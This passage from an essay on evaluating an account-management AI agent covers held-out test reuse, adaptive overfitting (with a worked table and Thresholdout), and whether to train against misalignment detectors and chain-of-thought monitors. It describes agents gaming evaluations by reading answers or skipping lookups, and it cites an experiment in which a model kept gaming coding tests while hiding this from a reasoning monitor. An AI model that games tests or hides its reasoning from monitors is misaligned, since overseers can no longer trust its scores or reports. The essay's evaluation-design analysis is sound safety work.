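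Mechanical rules also catch only what their designers anticipated. For the account agent, a gate could block a cancellation dated before the end of the notice period, but it would pass a wrong address that matched an outdated record. Wahi adds a safeguard that works without knowing how a system might cheat. The test includes a case that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. This can expose an agent that has read the answers, but not one that skips lookups, because that agent would fail the impossible case just as an honest system would.

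### When the evaluation's findings shape the reward

All of these repairs use a finding from the evaluation, which makes the evaluation less independent. If the company adds a penalty because its agent failed on customers with shared names, a good result on the same cases afterwards is weaker evidence than it would have been before. Ignoring the finding would keep the evaluation independent but leave customers with incorrect changes to their accounts.

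The more the company learns from the held-out cases, the less independent its evaluation becomes. Discovering that the agent skips lookups reduces that independence very little, but trying a hundred penalties and keeping whichever scores best reduces it much more, even if nobody reads a single case. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse because each new test depends on the results of earlier ones.

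Suppose a developer wants a rule that predicts which of the 400 held-out cases need a lookup, as half of them do. The developer tries rules based on single words, each of which appears in a random half of all requests and is unrelated to whether a lookup is needed. Every rule is right 50% of the time on new requests, but on these 400 cases chance moves its score by about 2.5 points in either direction. The developer keeps each rule that scores above 50%, reverses each one that scores below, and combines them all by majority vote.

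| Rules tried | Noise added to each answer | Vote's accuracy on the 400 cases | Accuracy on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | None | 66% | 50% |
| 400 | None | 79% | 50% |
| 100 | 5 points | 57% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 points | 54% | 50% |

(Expected values. Noise is the standard deviation of a random number added to the score before the developer sees it.)

The best single rule out of 100 would score only about 57%. Combining the kept rules inflates the score more, because each agrees with the held-out cases slightly more often than chance and the vote adds up these small advantages. The developer saw only overall scores. Wahi also lets the optimisation loop read only the held-out pass rate and never the failures. That is a sensible precaution, but the example shows that it is not enough when the loop reads the pass rate many times.

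The table also shows two remedies, limiting the number of questions and adding noise to the answers. But with 10 points of noise in the scores, an engineer will often miss a real drop from 90% to 80%.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) combines these remedies in a procedure called Thresholdout, which compares a system's score on a development set with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns only the development score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the developer needs fresh cases. The developer can therefore run many comparisons, as long as few expose overfitting. The formal guarantees need large samples, so they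 are probably of little use to a company with 200 pairs.

Fresh cases are the simplest remedy for a company of that size. On 400 fresh cases, the useless vote would score close to 50%. The company could write 600 pairs, seal them in three sets of 200, and open one set for each major decision, much as CHASE keeps one set sealed for its final test. Once the results from a set have influenced the reward, that set becomes development data.

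Results on small fresh sets can still be misleading. On Wahi's largest suite, an optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi thinks the close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a gain of 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases.

### Which measures to train on and which to reserve

A company with several good measures has to decide which ones to put into the reward. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues for reserving a good test for validation. The post gives an invented example about aligned AI systems, meaning systems that behave as their developers intend. A developer has many training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned system. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of the others, but a small change can make any failing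 system pass.

If the developer trains against the test, systems learn to pass it whether or not they are aligned, so a passing system is probably still aligned only 10% of the time. If the developer instead saves the test for the end and discards every failure, 18 of every 100 systems pass, and half of those are aligned. The developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get a system that passes.

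The advantage depends on what share of systems are aligned and how much more likely they are to pass than misaligned ones. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of systems are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, a passing system is aligned just 2% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the developer picks methods at random, without learning from earlier scores. Real developers learn from them, as the word rules illustrate, though MacDermott thinks overfitting is a much smaller problem for a reserved test than for a training objective.

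A comment on the post objects that training on a measure can also increase the share of good systems. The relationship is

odds of a good system after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of good systems / pass rate of bad ones)

With the reserved test, the odds that a passing system is good are (10/90) × (90/10) = 1, a probability of 50%. Suppose instead that training on the test makes every system pass but also raises the share of good systems from 10% to 60%. The developer then gets a good system 60% of the time, which is better than 50%, even though the test no longer distinguishes good systems from bad ones. The developer would need another measure to find out that training had helped.

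*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively recommends training on some measures of model behaviour, perhaps many, and reserving others for evaluation. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In favour of training on such measures, the essay argues that developers already train on imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion of an answer, and that today's models are fairly well behaved as a result. Against it, the essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that optimising against a detector partly favours faults that are harder to detect. It also cites an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning kept gaming its coding tests but stopped making this obvious in what it wrote.

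For the account agent, the choice of which measures to train on and which to hold out can depend on how easily an agent could satisfy each one without doing the work. A comparison of the customer database before and after a change is hard to game, so the company can reasonably train on it. A model judge that reads the agent's explanations is easier to fool and is more useful held out for evaluation. Monitors that a developer leaves out of training can still become less reliable as training changes the system's behaviour.

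The company should also leave at least one whole type of fault out of the reward. For example, it might penalise skipped lookups for shared names and hold out the cases where the database silently fails to save a change. If failures become less common on the first type and more common on the second, the penalty has moved the skipping from one check to another.
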